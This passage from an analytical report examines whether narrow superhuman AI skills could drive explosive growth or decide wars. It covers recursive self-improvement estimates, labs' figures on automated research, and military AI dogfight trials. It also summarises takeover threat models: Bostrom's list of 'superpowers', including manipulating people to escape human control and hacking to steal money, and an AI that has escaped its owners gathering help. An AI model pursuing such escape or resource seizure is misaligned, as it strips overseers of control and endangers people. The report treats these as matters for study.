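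It also leaves out AI that is narrow but autonomous. Sytsma's agents are perfect substitutes for workers, so Agent World has no weak links. Suppose instead that agents can do only a share a of all tasks, that people are free to move to the rest, and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. With n agents per worker, each as productive as a worker, effective labour as a multiple of the human workforce is

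1 / (a²/n + (1 − a)²)

This holds until a reaches n/(1 + n). Beyond that point, people and agents share some tasks, and effective labour is 1 + n.

| Share of tasks agents can do | 9 agents per worker | 999 agents per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 80% | 9.0 | 25 |
| 95% | 10 | 294 |
| 100% (Agent World) | 10 | 1,000 |

Output rises by less than effective labour, because labour has an exponent of 0.65 in Sytsma's formula. With nine agents per worker, agents able to do a fifth of all tasks would raise output by about a third, and agents able to do half would multiply it by 2.3, before any resulting changes in capital or research. Tool World's gain by 2045 is only 3 percent. Covering half of all tasks would take a very large number of narrow systems, and a typical run of the model may have far fewer than nine agents per worker. But the calculation suggests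 that autonomy could raise output substantially without general intelligence. Breadth matters most in the explosive runs, because even a thousand agents per worker are of little use if people still have to do half the tasks.

### The exceptional skill

A system that was superhuman only at AI research might escape these limits, because it could help build a better AI researcher and eventually systems that do other work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for the end point, where an AI can design and develop its own successor without people, and adds, "We are not there yet".

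AI research is narrow in subject but involves many different tasks. Epoch AI divides it into more than sixty tasks in six categories and rates how far current AI automates each. An AI that did all of them better than any person would be more like a superhuman professional than a chess engine.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress could keep accelerating without more computing power or more researchers. They start from algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when it takes less computing to train a model to a given level. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help people find still better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

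e₁ + e₂ × e₃ > 1

Each e is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. The first measures how existing efficiency affects the flow of improvements, the second how efficiency affects capability, and the third how capability affects the flow of improvements.

Suppose e₁ is 0.3. By itself, this means growth slows, because a 1 percent rise in efficiency raises the flow of improvements by less than 1 percent. If e₂ is 0.5 and e₃ is 1, the total is 0.8 and growth still slows. If e₃ is 1.6, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates. An AI that did all the research could therefore fail to set off an explosion if the difficulty of finding improvements rose fast enough.

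Cunningham and colleagues then use rough data to estimate the loop's strength. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year. Using Epoch's Capabilities Index, they calculate that a one-point rise in capability would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the gain since coding agents arrived has been about 9 percent per point, so the loop has about 60 percent of the strength it needs. The estimate relies on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, and they think the effect has been growing. In a note for METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

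Crossing the threshold might not be obvious at the time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) represents a similar condition with a reproduction number that must exceed one, and finds that AI development could pass it before progress visibly speeds up. Progress can also be rapid while the number is below one, for example because of more computing power.

### Two requirements instead of one

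Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that the loop requires AI to improve in both capability, the share of research tasks it can do, and efficiency, the amount it gets done per unit of computing on tasks it can already do. If only efficiency improves, the people doing the remaining tasks limit progress. The same chips have to cover more tasks if only capability improves, and the supply of automated researchers doesn't grow.

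Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a return that must exceed one. The return on efficiency is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs, which is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. The return on capability is the rate at which the human-only share of research shrinks, divided by the product of (1 − σ) and the growth rate of research inputs, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. This return is 3.45.

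Both estimated returns meet their requirements, though efficiency only barely does, and the estimates are very uncertain. The 95 percent range is 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times, both requirements held in 49 percent of draws, and only efficiency failed in another 37 percent. He warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence. Better data on efficiency would help most, since estimates of its annual growth from his four sources range from 0.09 log points (about 9 percent) to 1.17 (more than tripling).

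Tadepalli derives the capability figure from METR's time horizons by assuming that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. That assumption is weak, because in the freelance projects described earlier, the time a person needed was a poor predictor of whether AI would succeed. But the figure has a wide margin for error. With his other central estimates unchanged, the return on capability would fall to one only if the time horizon's doubling time rose from 131 days to 15 months.

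### What could stall the loop

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and the rest to final training runs. Tadepalli leaves computing for experiments out of his model. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether more thinking could replace this computing, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their results were inconclusive.

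AI may also speed up some kinds of algorithmic work much more than others, and the slower kinds then limit overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting short-lived acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing a new kind of model.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that capability can become infinite in finite time, as some models predict, only if the time needed for each cycle of the loop rapidly approaches zero. Even if it doesn't, growth could still be faster than exponential.

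### The laboratories' own figures

Anthropic and OpenAI publish most of the evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of that code has become the constraint, or weak link, at the company. Merging more code also doesn't necessarily lead to more discoveries.

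To measure the work more broadly, Anthropic sorted its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the time people spend on it, and rated how far AI had automated it, according to Tadepalli. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and hasn't published the list of tasks, so outsiders can't check the result.

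An AI can lead a quarter of the work without speeding up progress much. Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview, but the company estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take an effect roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that estimate, suggesting that overall progress would double if staff really worked about five times faster, so a true fourfold gain would nearly be enough. Anthropic's two claims are easier to reconcile if staff overestimate how much AI helps them.

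OpenAI's *Research acceleration* claims that, by the company's own measurements, it has reached its previously announced goal of an automated research intern, which does well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI has also said that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. That figure measures how much OpenAI uses AI, not how much it benefits. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that existing evidence is too limited to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that this evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

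### From better AI research to a richer economy

Even a self-sustaining loop might not make the economy grow faster. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capability that improves algorithms, which is all the loop needs, from the broad capabilities that raise economic output. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, better algorithms must keep improving them fast enough, which might not happen if, for example, developers lack data on practical work. The gains might then stay within coding, mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the answer. Jones estimates that unlimited free software would make the United States about 2 percent richer, which suggests how small the direct economic benefit could be.

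The benefits could spread in two ways. Progress on tasks that are easy to check might eventually carry over to those that aren't. An AI company can also sell its better models and spend the money on chips and data, which strengthens the feedback loop even if the rest of the economy has hardly changed. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* calculates that, with such feedback, automating only 13 percent of tasks could be enough for explosive growth, but it assumes that tasks only people can do never hold back output. If these weak links do limit output, growth would trail off unless AI kept taking over new tasks quickly enough, so a superhuman AI researcher would have to produce systems that could do much more than AI research.

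## Arguments that one superhuman capability could decide a conflict

Weak links limit how much one superhuman skill can add to an economy, but they may make the same skill more dangerous in a war. A country can lose because one thing fails, such as its radar network or the secrecy of its submarines' positions. Several writers conclude that an AI well short of AGI could decide a conflict if it had the right skill.

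Their case depends on four claims. First, an AI can become superhuman at a skill that matters in war while it is still poor at much else. Second, that skill can either defeat the opponent by itself or supply whatever else victory requires. Third, the victory would come before rivals copy the skill or protect themselves against it. Fourth, the victory would give the winner lasting control. Astra's results in computer security already show how uneven a model's skills can be, so most of the dispute is about the last three claims.

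### One skill that yields the others

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered how an AI with an uneven set of skills might gain a decisive strategic advantage, one sufficient for "complete world domination". *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading guide to the book, lists the six "superpowers" he thought would most help an AI take control.

| Superpower | What it would give the AI |
|---|---|
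| Intelligence amplification | A more intelligent version of itself |
| Strategizing | Ways to reach distant goals and overcome opposition |
| Social manipulation | Human support, and escape from human control |
| Hacking | Stolen computers, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Weapons, surveillance and space transport |
| Economic productivity | Money |

Bostrom was thinking of an AI that acts for itself, but a government controlling such a system would want most of the same things. He measured each superpower against the abilities of other agents at the time, so hacking skill that would count as a superpower today would no longer count if every major country had it.

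One superhuman capability might be enough because an AI could use it to gain the others. An AI that was very good at AI research could build the social skills it lacked. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one reader suggests that an AI superhuman at manipulation could persuade human researchers to improve it, and that one superhuman at hacking could steal the money to pay them.

These conversions take more ability than the list suggests. A hacker who steals a billion dollars still has to hide it, hire people with it and direct their work for months. A general-purpose model might manage some of that. Bostrom's argument therefore gives much stronger reason to worry about a broad model with one exceptional skill than about a system that can do only one thing.

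### A lower bar than world domination

An AI could do terrible harm without dominating the world. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) introduces the term "major strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to threaten a global catastrophe, which Sotala defines as one that kills at least ten million people. He also argues that people worry about superintelligence only because it would include the abilities needed for a takeover, so an AI with only those abilities would be just as dangerous.

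Sotala calls these abilities crucial capabilities and concentrates on cyberwarfare, biological warfare and social manipulation. In the abstract of his chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, he writes that they could emerge anywhere between near-term narrow AI and full superintelligence. How much skill an AI needs depends on the defences it faces, so no fixed test score could mark the point at which it becomes dangerous.

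He adds that catastrophe doesn't require superhuman intelligence, since whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war. This is true, but the arsenal would do the damage, and the person would need only the authority to use it. An AI with a crucial capability would also need something to use it on or with.

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" agents instead of AGI. These are AI agents that are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. This includes predicting what people and organisations will do, persuading them, building coalitions, and carrying out plans that last years. The author expects existential risk from AI to begin not before agents reach human level at strategic action, but probably soon after. Such an agent wouldn't have to be AGI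 by most definitions, because it could pay people to do things it couldn't, such as solving a Rubik's Cube by hand.

The post makes a good case that AGI is the wrong threshold, but a weak one that a narrow skill is enough. Its author says that strategic ability, like intelligence, is not a single capability, and that the people who have it are generals, statesmen and heads of large companies. When a reader objected that a strategically brilliant program on a laptop would be harmless, the author replied that it wouldn't meet the definition, which also requires the resources to rival the most capable human groups. This makes the danger partly true by definition, since an agent that already has the skill and resources to outmanoeuvre everybody is obviously dangerous. The definition doesn't explain how the agent would get those resources.

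Another reader pointed out that people will have AI tools too, so an AI agent would have to outperform people who use them. The author accepted that this could in principle keep people ahead but doubted it would last, since an agent could use most of the same tools.

### Conflict may change before growth does

If one skill can decide a conflict, the balance of power could shift while economic statistics still look normal. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that this is a real possibility. He is mainly concerned with what he calls the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He thinks it could come years before world output starts growing noticeably faster, by which he means 9 percent a year or more.

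AI could transform the economy and win a war at different times, because each effect depends on when the necessary AI arrives and how long it takes to put into use. Suppose AI good enough to transform the economy arrives in 2030 and takes five years to spread, while AI good enough to win a war arrives in 2032 and takes a year to deploy. The military effect would then come in 2033, two years before the economic one, even though the AI behind it arrived later. Anyone who expects the two effects to come together would have to explain why both the arrival dates and the delays should match.

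Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the delay might be shorter in politics and war. AI has to be cheaper than workers to replace them across an economy, but a political faction could afford a single AI adviser that cost a million dollars a day to run. Faster economic growth requires new factories and products, whereas conquest can be quick, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years. Governments in a cold war might also keep their best AI off the market, so that it changed the military balance without affecting economic output. People using powerful AI tools could also bring about a point of no return, even if the AI didn't act on its own.

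Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European expansion. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output didn't accelerate much until around 1850. This shows that conquest can come long before rapid growth. It is poor evidence that a single superior skill is enough to win, because the Europeans had better ships and weapons, Cortés had thousands of local allies, and disease killed a huge share of the people he was fighting. Kokotajlo himself warns against relying heavily on the analogy.

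Kokotajlo describes his view as a strong opinion, lightly held, and says the point of no return could also come after growth speeds up. The AI researcher Paul Christiano told him that he still expected growth to accelerate first, because AI will shorten the time needed to develop and sell new products. There is also reason to doubt that armed forces would move faster than firms. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), reports the view of Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, that AI's military impact depends mostly on "the assimilation process" and not on the technology. A new fighter or command system needs training, doctrine and spare parts. A cyberweapon needs much less of this, so Kokotajlo's argument is probably strongest for cyberweapons.

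### Why breaking is easier than building

Jones observes that an attacker needs to break only one weak link, so weak links may speed up the harm from AI while delaying its benefits. He gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

The earlier example of an economy with 20 designers and 80 other workers shows how large the difference can be. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1/2, making design ten times more productive raised output by 22 percent if nobody changed jobs. If an attacker instead cuts design to a tenth of its normal level, output falls to

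1 / (0.2/0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.36

of what it was, a loss of 64 percent. If design stops completely, so does everything else.

The asymmetry depends on design being hard to replace. When σ is 2, the same tenfold improvement raises output by 105 percent, and the same attack lowers it by only 25 percent. Even losing design completely reduces output by only 36 percent. A country can therefore limit the damage by arranging substitutes in advance, such as spare transformers, paper records, or a second payment system.

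Backups also make it harder for an attacker to disable even one essential function. Suppose a country depends on 100 functions, and an attacker has some independent chance of disabling each system that performs one. A function fails only if all of its systems fail.

| Systems per function | Chance that at least one function fails, if each attack works 2% of the time | The same, if each attack works 20% of the time |
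|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 2 | 4% | 98% |
| 3 | Less than 0.1% | 55% |
| 4 | Almost 0% | 15% |

An ordinary attacker will probably break something if there are no backups and will probably fail if each function has a backup. An attacker whose success rate is ten times higher can defeat a single backup almost every time, so the defender needs three backups to reduce the risk to 15 percent. Extra copies help much less if they all run the same software, because one flaw could disable every copy at once. An analogue backup, such as a valve turned by hand, avoids this problem because it has no software to attack. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) recommends analogue backups partly for this reason, along with research on how to disable hostile AI agents.

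Defenders can also use a superhuman model to find and repair flaws in their own systems before an enemy finds them. Whether this favours defence depends on who searches first and how quickly the repairs reach every machine. An attacker has the advantage if nobody else knows that the model exists, or if the target is a power station whose operators can't easily update its old controllers. If both sides have similar models, a defender who can install repairs quickly may be safer than before.

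### Three skills that might be enough

People who think one capability could decide a war most often cite a cyberattack that disables the enemy, a way to find all the enemy's nuclear weapons, and command decisions that are consistently better than those of human generals, though each would need substantial support to be decisive.

| Capability | What else must hold | Where general ability comes in |
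|---|---|---|
| Disabling cyberattack | Access to isolated networks, secrecy until the attack, damage that lasts, no nuclear reply | Persuading insiders, and timing the attack to suit other forces |
| Locating nuclear forces | Enough sensors, weapons that arrive before the targets move, almost no misses | Inventing and building the sensors, and planning the strike |
| Superior command | Good information, forces that follow orders, steady supplies | Most of the skill itself |

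People could supply much of this general ability. A state already has spies, engineers and staff officers, so it might need only a narrow system that does the one thing they can't. An AI acting alone would have to do everything else itself or find people willing to help. One superhuman capability is therefore more likely to be enough for a powerful state than for an AI that has escaped its owners' control.

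In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Alex Weisiger (2025), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that even AGI would bring easy victories. He accepts that cyberspace is the most plausible area for a machine to far outperform people. But he points out that no cyberattack has disabled a whole society, although countries such as Russia have had strong reasons to try. He also notes that defenders have disconnected ("air gapped") many critical systems from outside networks, and that AI has no reliable way to reach them.

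An insider can carry malicious code into an isolated network on a portable drive, but this route is unreliable because the attacker needs an insider at each site. Superhuman skill at finding software flaws doesn't provide insiders, though superhuman persuasion might, so an attack of this kind draws on more than one of Bostrom's superpowers.

Cyberweapons are also hard to use as threats. In the blog post *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale distinguishes capabilities that a country can reveal and still use from those that work only while they are secret. Nuclear weapons still work after a country announces them, but an unknown flaw in an enemy's power grid is useful only until the enemy learns about it. A country that finds one therefore can't reveal it as proof of strength. It can only exploit the flaw or keep quiet, and exploiting it against a nuclear power risks nuclear retaliation.

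### Finding every nuclear weapon

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second strike, the ability to absorb an attack and still do unacceptable damage to the attacker. If both sides have this ability, neither gains by attacking first. To gain a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, an attacker must therefore defeat its second strike, and pimpale lists several ways to do so. The attacker could kill the leaders who would order retaliation, destroy the missiles and submarines that would carry it out, or survive it behind missile defences and shelters. Deterrence can also fail if one side's leaders would never retaliate or the other side's leaders don't care how many of their people die.

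An attacker has to find the weapons before destroying them, and those on missile submarines are the hardest to find. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster, so that by 2040 navies have sensors otherwise expected around 2130. This progress would overtake the stealth of all twelve Columbia-class submarines the United States plans to build before the last one went on its first patrol. The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast, but it describes how a narrow advance could upset the nuclear balance, since a system can pick submarines out of sonar recordings without being able to write essays or run a business.

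Even very good detection leaves an attacker with a lot of risk. If an enemy has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent chance p of finding and sinking each one, the chance of sinking all ten is p¹⁰.

| Chance of sinking each submarine | Chance that all ten sink | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 65% |
| 95% | 60% | 40% |
| 99% | 90% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 1% |

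At 99 percent per submarine, the attacker still has a one in ten chance of leaving a submarine that could destroy several cities. In practice the outcomes wouldn't be independent, because sensors that worked as designed might find every submarine, while sensors the enemy had learned to fool might miss several. That dependence raises the odds of complete success, but the decision to attack then rests on one technology that nobody has tried in a nuclear war. The attacker would also have to destroy land-based missiles and bombers at the same time, and build and place enough sensors and weapons without the enemy noticing.

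Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders taking such a gamble. He assumes that nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find, and the scenario of Pruet and colleagues describes how that might change. But he also relies on the fact that one successful retaliatory strike could do intolerable damage, and better sensors would not reduce that damage. An attacker would probably also want excellent missile defences, which would take a second breakthrough and a great deal of manufacturing. A superhuman ability to locate submarines could therefore make a crisis much more dangerous without giving anyone a dependable way to win.

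### Outthinking the enemy

Superior command is the least narrow of the three. A commander has to understand politics, supplies, terrain and people, so strategically superhuman agents sound a lot like AGI. Weisiger argues that even a perfect commander would often lose, because opponents in war learn to be unpredictable.

In a simple game, an attacker can strike in the north or the south, the defender can guard only one, and the attack succeeds only where there is no guard. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, the attacker wins half the time, however intelligent it is. Real generals have habits, and their plans leak, so a superhuman commander would win more than half the time against most of them. But this advantage comes from the opponent's mistakes, and it shrinks as the opponent learns to avoid them.

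Weisiger's historical example is Germany's defeat of France in 1940. The German plan depended on deceiving the Allies about the main line of attack. If the French and British had recognised the plan sooner and moved forces towards the Ardennes, they might have cut off and surrounded the attackers. A superhuman planner might have found the same plan, or a better one, but it would still have been a gamble. Against a well-prepared defence, even the attack with the fewest losses might still have very heavy ones.

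Machines could also decide a conflict by acting faster. Weisiger accepts that swarms of drones moving at machine speed might overwhelm local defences, and that AI would widen the gap between modern and backward armies. He adds that many benefits of speed would be available well before AGI, which supports the case for narrow systems. However, an army that relies on drones will lose them quickly in a war between equals, so the value of its software is limited by how fast its factories can replace them. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor* likewise judges autonomous weapons unlikely to pose a global catastrophic risk in the near term, because of their cost and limits on how many manufacturers can produce.

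Speed also brings dangers. Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini respond to each other's moves in strategic scenarios. Even models that recognised the risk of escalation could keep escalating in response to each other. Mazarr calls the evidence anecdotal because he ran only a few scenarios. If the pattern holds more widely, handing command to fast machines could start a war that neither government wanted, whichever side had the better model.

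### Turning a victory into control

Destroying an enemy's power grid doesn't make its people obey. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, because it could require safety from every present and future attack. A country with the power to kill millions might have what Sotala calls a major strategic advantage and still fall far short of what Bostrom calls a decisive one.

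Weisiger thinks political obstacles would remain even after a complete battlefield victory. The United States failed to impose the governments it wanted in Afghanistan and Iraq, for reasons other than a shortage of military power. AI propaganda might not help, because no message, however good, can make people act against their core interests, and people who suspect that a machine wrote it may resist more stubbornly. This argument is persuasive if the victor wants a stable, friendly government, but less so if it only wants to stop its rivals from building advanced AI, since that requires far less cooperation from the population.

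The blogger pimpale uses roughly that lower standard. An actor has a decisive advantage if it can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while continuing its own development, and would plausibly be willing to do so. The test includes willingness because many actors avoid risk or have moral or political limits on what they will do. Willingness mattered in the early Cold War, when the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them before the Soviet Union did. Some senior officers wanted a preventive war, but President Eisenhower recoiled from the number of deaths, and the United States did not use its enormous lead to take over the world.

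Rivals can't count on such restraint, though. According to pimpale, *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that countries which believe an opponent is close to a decisive advantage will have a strong reason to sabotage or bomb its AI projects first. This wouldn't be difficult, because data centres are large and hard to hide. The belief that one capability will be decisive could therefore cause a war even if it is wrong. Weisiger, by contrast, thinks that a first mover gains little, and that leaders who understand this will have less reason to race or strike early.

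### How long a lead lasts

Whether a rival has time to respond depends on how fast the leader's advantage fades. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models two economic blocs that get AGI, one slightly before the other. Sytsma calls an economic advantage decisive if it keeps growing until the follower can no longer catch up.

The leader starts with better AI, wider use of it and more hardware. Imitation and leaks reduce the lead in quality. If they reduce it by 14 percent a year, half of it disappears in about five years. But the leader also learns from using its AI, and better AI encourages wider use. While there is enough hardware, the lead grows instead of shrinking if

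β × ρ > λ₁ × λ₂

Here β is how strongly wider use improves quality, ρ is how strongly quality increases use, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the rates at which the leads in quality and use would shrink on their own. Suppose both leads would shrink by 20 percent a year. If β and ρ are 0.1, the left side of the condition is 0.01 and the right side is 0.04, and the overall lead shrinks by about 10 percent a year. If β and ρ are 0.3, the left side is 0.09, and the lead grows by about 10 percent a year. A moderate change in how much a country learns from use can therefore turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. The leader can also spend its higher income on more hardware, which creates a second feedback loop.

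Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The lead grew in about 79 percent of them, and in about half, the leader was at least 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years. With fast-moving investment, lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of simulations with a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 percent but hardly changed how often the lead grew.

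These results reflect the chosen inputs more than the world. In some runs, better AI directly speeds up the development of still better AI, so a lead in quality grows on its own. Sytsma let the yearly growth of that lead range evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which makes it positive in about five runs out of eight. Runs with positive growth always diverge, and they produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without this self-improvement, only 82, about 5 percent, ended with such a gap. Where the lead grew but stayed under a hundredfold, the leader was on average just 30 percent richer after 20 years, which few people would call decisive.

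The follower's chances of stopping the leader also depend on self-improvement. Sytsma tested a package of measures that restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its progress, starting once the leader is five times richer than the follower. At medium strength, the measures prevented 68 percent of the hundredfold gaps in runs without self-improvement, but only 6 percent in runs with it.

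The model measures income, not military force, and Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage doesn't mean the leader can coerce anyone. The model also assumes that AI can do all human work. A country that leads in only one skill would get much less from the feedback loops. Superhuman hacking adds little to national income, so it wouldn't pay for much new hardware, and both the attacker and the defenders learn from each attack. Unless the skill is AI research, a narrow military lead will probably fade, and a government that knows this may feel pressure to use it early.

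## Controlled contests between AI systems and military experts

Armed forces and research groups have tested AI systems on some of the skills that might matter in a war. They have matched the systems against fighter pilots, drone racers and military planners, or timed them on simulated network attacks. Air combat has the longest record of such tests. A narrow AI system beat an expert pilot in simulation in 2020, and similar software now flies real fighter aircraft.

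### Five duels in simulation

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether software could learn to dogfight, or fight another aircraft at close range. Eight teams spent less than a year building AI pilots for a simulated F-16 fighter. The winner, an agent called Falco from the small company Heron Systems, then faced an Air Force pilot who had graduated from the F-16 Weapons Instructor Course. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, report that the two fought five duels from starting positions that favoured neither side. Falco won all five, usually by scoring hits as soon as the aircraft met.

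Lockheed Martin's agent, the runner-up, also beat a graduate of that course 5–0 (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*). So the result didn't depend on one company's software. If Falco and Banger had been equally good, Falco would have had a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five duels. But an agent that wins 55 percent of its duels would have about a 1 in 20 chance of doing the same, so the size of Falco's advantage is uncertain.

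The scoring rewarded precise aim. Neither side fired a gun. Each aircraft instead did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone extending from its nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

D = (3000 − d) / 2500, for d between 500 and 3,000.

Damage therefore built up twice as fast at 500 feet as at 1,750. Pope and colleagues give the cone's angle as two degrees, so it was about 17 feet wide at 500 feet and 105 feet at 3,000. A commentator for DARPA credited Falco with "superhuman aiming ability", according to Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020). Aviation Week's *DARPA* reports that the cone also meant Heron did not have to teach Falco when to pull a trigger.

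Falco's biggest advantage was perfect information. The simulator gave it the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft, without the errors of real sensors. DeMay and colleagues call this unrealistic. They designed Banger's display to show him the same information, but he had to read it in a virtual-reality headset while he flew.

Training rules normally forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or to take certain head-on gunshots. The simulation didn't enforce these rules, and both aircraft broke them routinely. Banger told Aviation Week that years of following them had made him reluctant to take such shots, and Falco exploited this reluctance. Falco's advantage might carry over to a real war, where the rules wouldn't apply but pilots would still have the habits they formed in training.

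Other conditions helped the human. Banger sat in a chair and didn't feel the strong forces of tight turns. He could also learn between duels, while the organisers barred the agents from learning during the event. In the last duel he took the fight down towards the minimum altitude, because earlier versions of the software had often broken that limit when defending. Heron had fixed the fault and Banger still lost, but he survived longer than before. The five duels together took only about ten minutes, so the contest hardly tested what a human opponent could work out with more time.

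Falco had far more practice than Banger. Heron trained it for about five weeks on at least four billion examples, against a league of 102 other agents. Aviation Week equates this training to 30 years of flying, whereas Banger had a little over 2,000 hours in the F-16. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) quotes the agency's programme manager as saying that the AI had consistently beaten a human "in this limited environment".

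### Real aircraft, unpublished scores

DARPA and the Air Force next put AI agents into the X-62A, an F-16 modified to test flight software, and began flights in December 2022. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that in September 2023 the X-62A fought mock dogfights against F-16s flown by people. The tests began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour.

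*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the X-62A carried safety pilots who could switch the AI off but never had to during the dogfights. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of software over 21 flights. The agents also followed the training rules, which Falco had not been required to do.

DARPA's programme manager told reporters that the score of the dogfights was classified, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He also said that the purpose was to show that AI agents could be tested safely, Defense One (2024) reports. The flights are therefore good evidence that learned software can control a fighter near another aircraft, but they don't show whether it fights better than a person. In May 2024 the Secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall, rode in the front seat during another AI-flown dogfight, Fortune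 (2024) reports.

Brandon Tseng, co-founder of Shield AI, which bought Heron in 2021, told The War Zone that the company's fighter pilot software wins 99.9 percent of engagements. He did not specify the opponents or conditions, and his company sells the software. An agent would have to win about 3,000 engagements in a row to support that figure at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Nobody could stage that many against human pilots in real aircraft, so the figure presumably comes from simulation.

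### Longer range and more aircraft

Since then the tests have moved beyond dogfights. Modern fighter pilots usually try to hit each other's aircraft with missiles from beyond visual range, so they have to find the enemy with sensors and decide when to shoot.

In May and June 2025 the Swedish company Saab flew its Gripen E fighter with Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing. Defense News (2025) reports that Centaur took over long-range manoeuvring and recommended missile shots, and that fitting it to the aircraft took only six months. On the third flight Centaur faced a Gripen D with a pilot aboard, according to The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*. Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reported in November 2026 that Saab had since flown its own agents in similar scenarios. These accounts come from the companies and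 do not include a score.

AI pilots have also begun to fly without the perfect information they had in 2020. In April 2026 the X-62A made 27 autonomous intercepts of a real T-38 jet over eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor. Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). An intercept is easier than a fight because the target may not be fighting back.

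An AI agent has also flown an ordinary F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, whose pilot can take back control with a switch. DARPA (2026) plans to use F-16s converted this way to test combat between several aircraft beyond visual range. The general then in charge of the programme said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform in the confusion of war.

On October 26, 2026, Shield AI's software flew a group of uncrewed combat aircraft as they practised tactics against targets beyond visual range. The company didn't say how many, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*, but *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026) puts the number at two. Flying in coordination is a step beyond the duels of 2020, though again there is no published result against human opponents. The aircraft and sensors are far more realistic than those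 in the 2020 simulation that Falco won, but that simulation still provides the clearest public score.

### Drone racing

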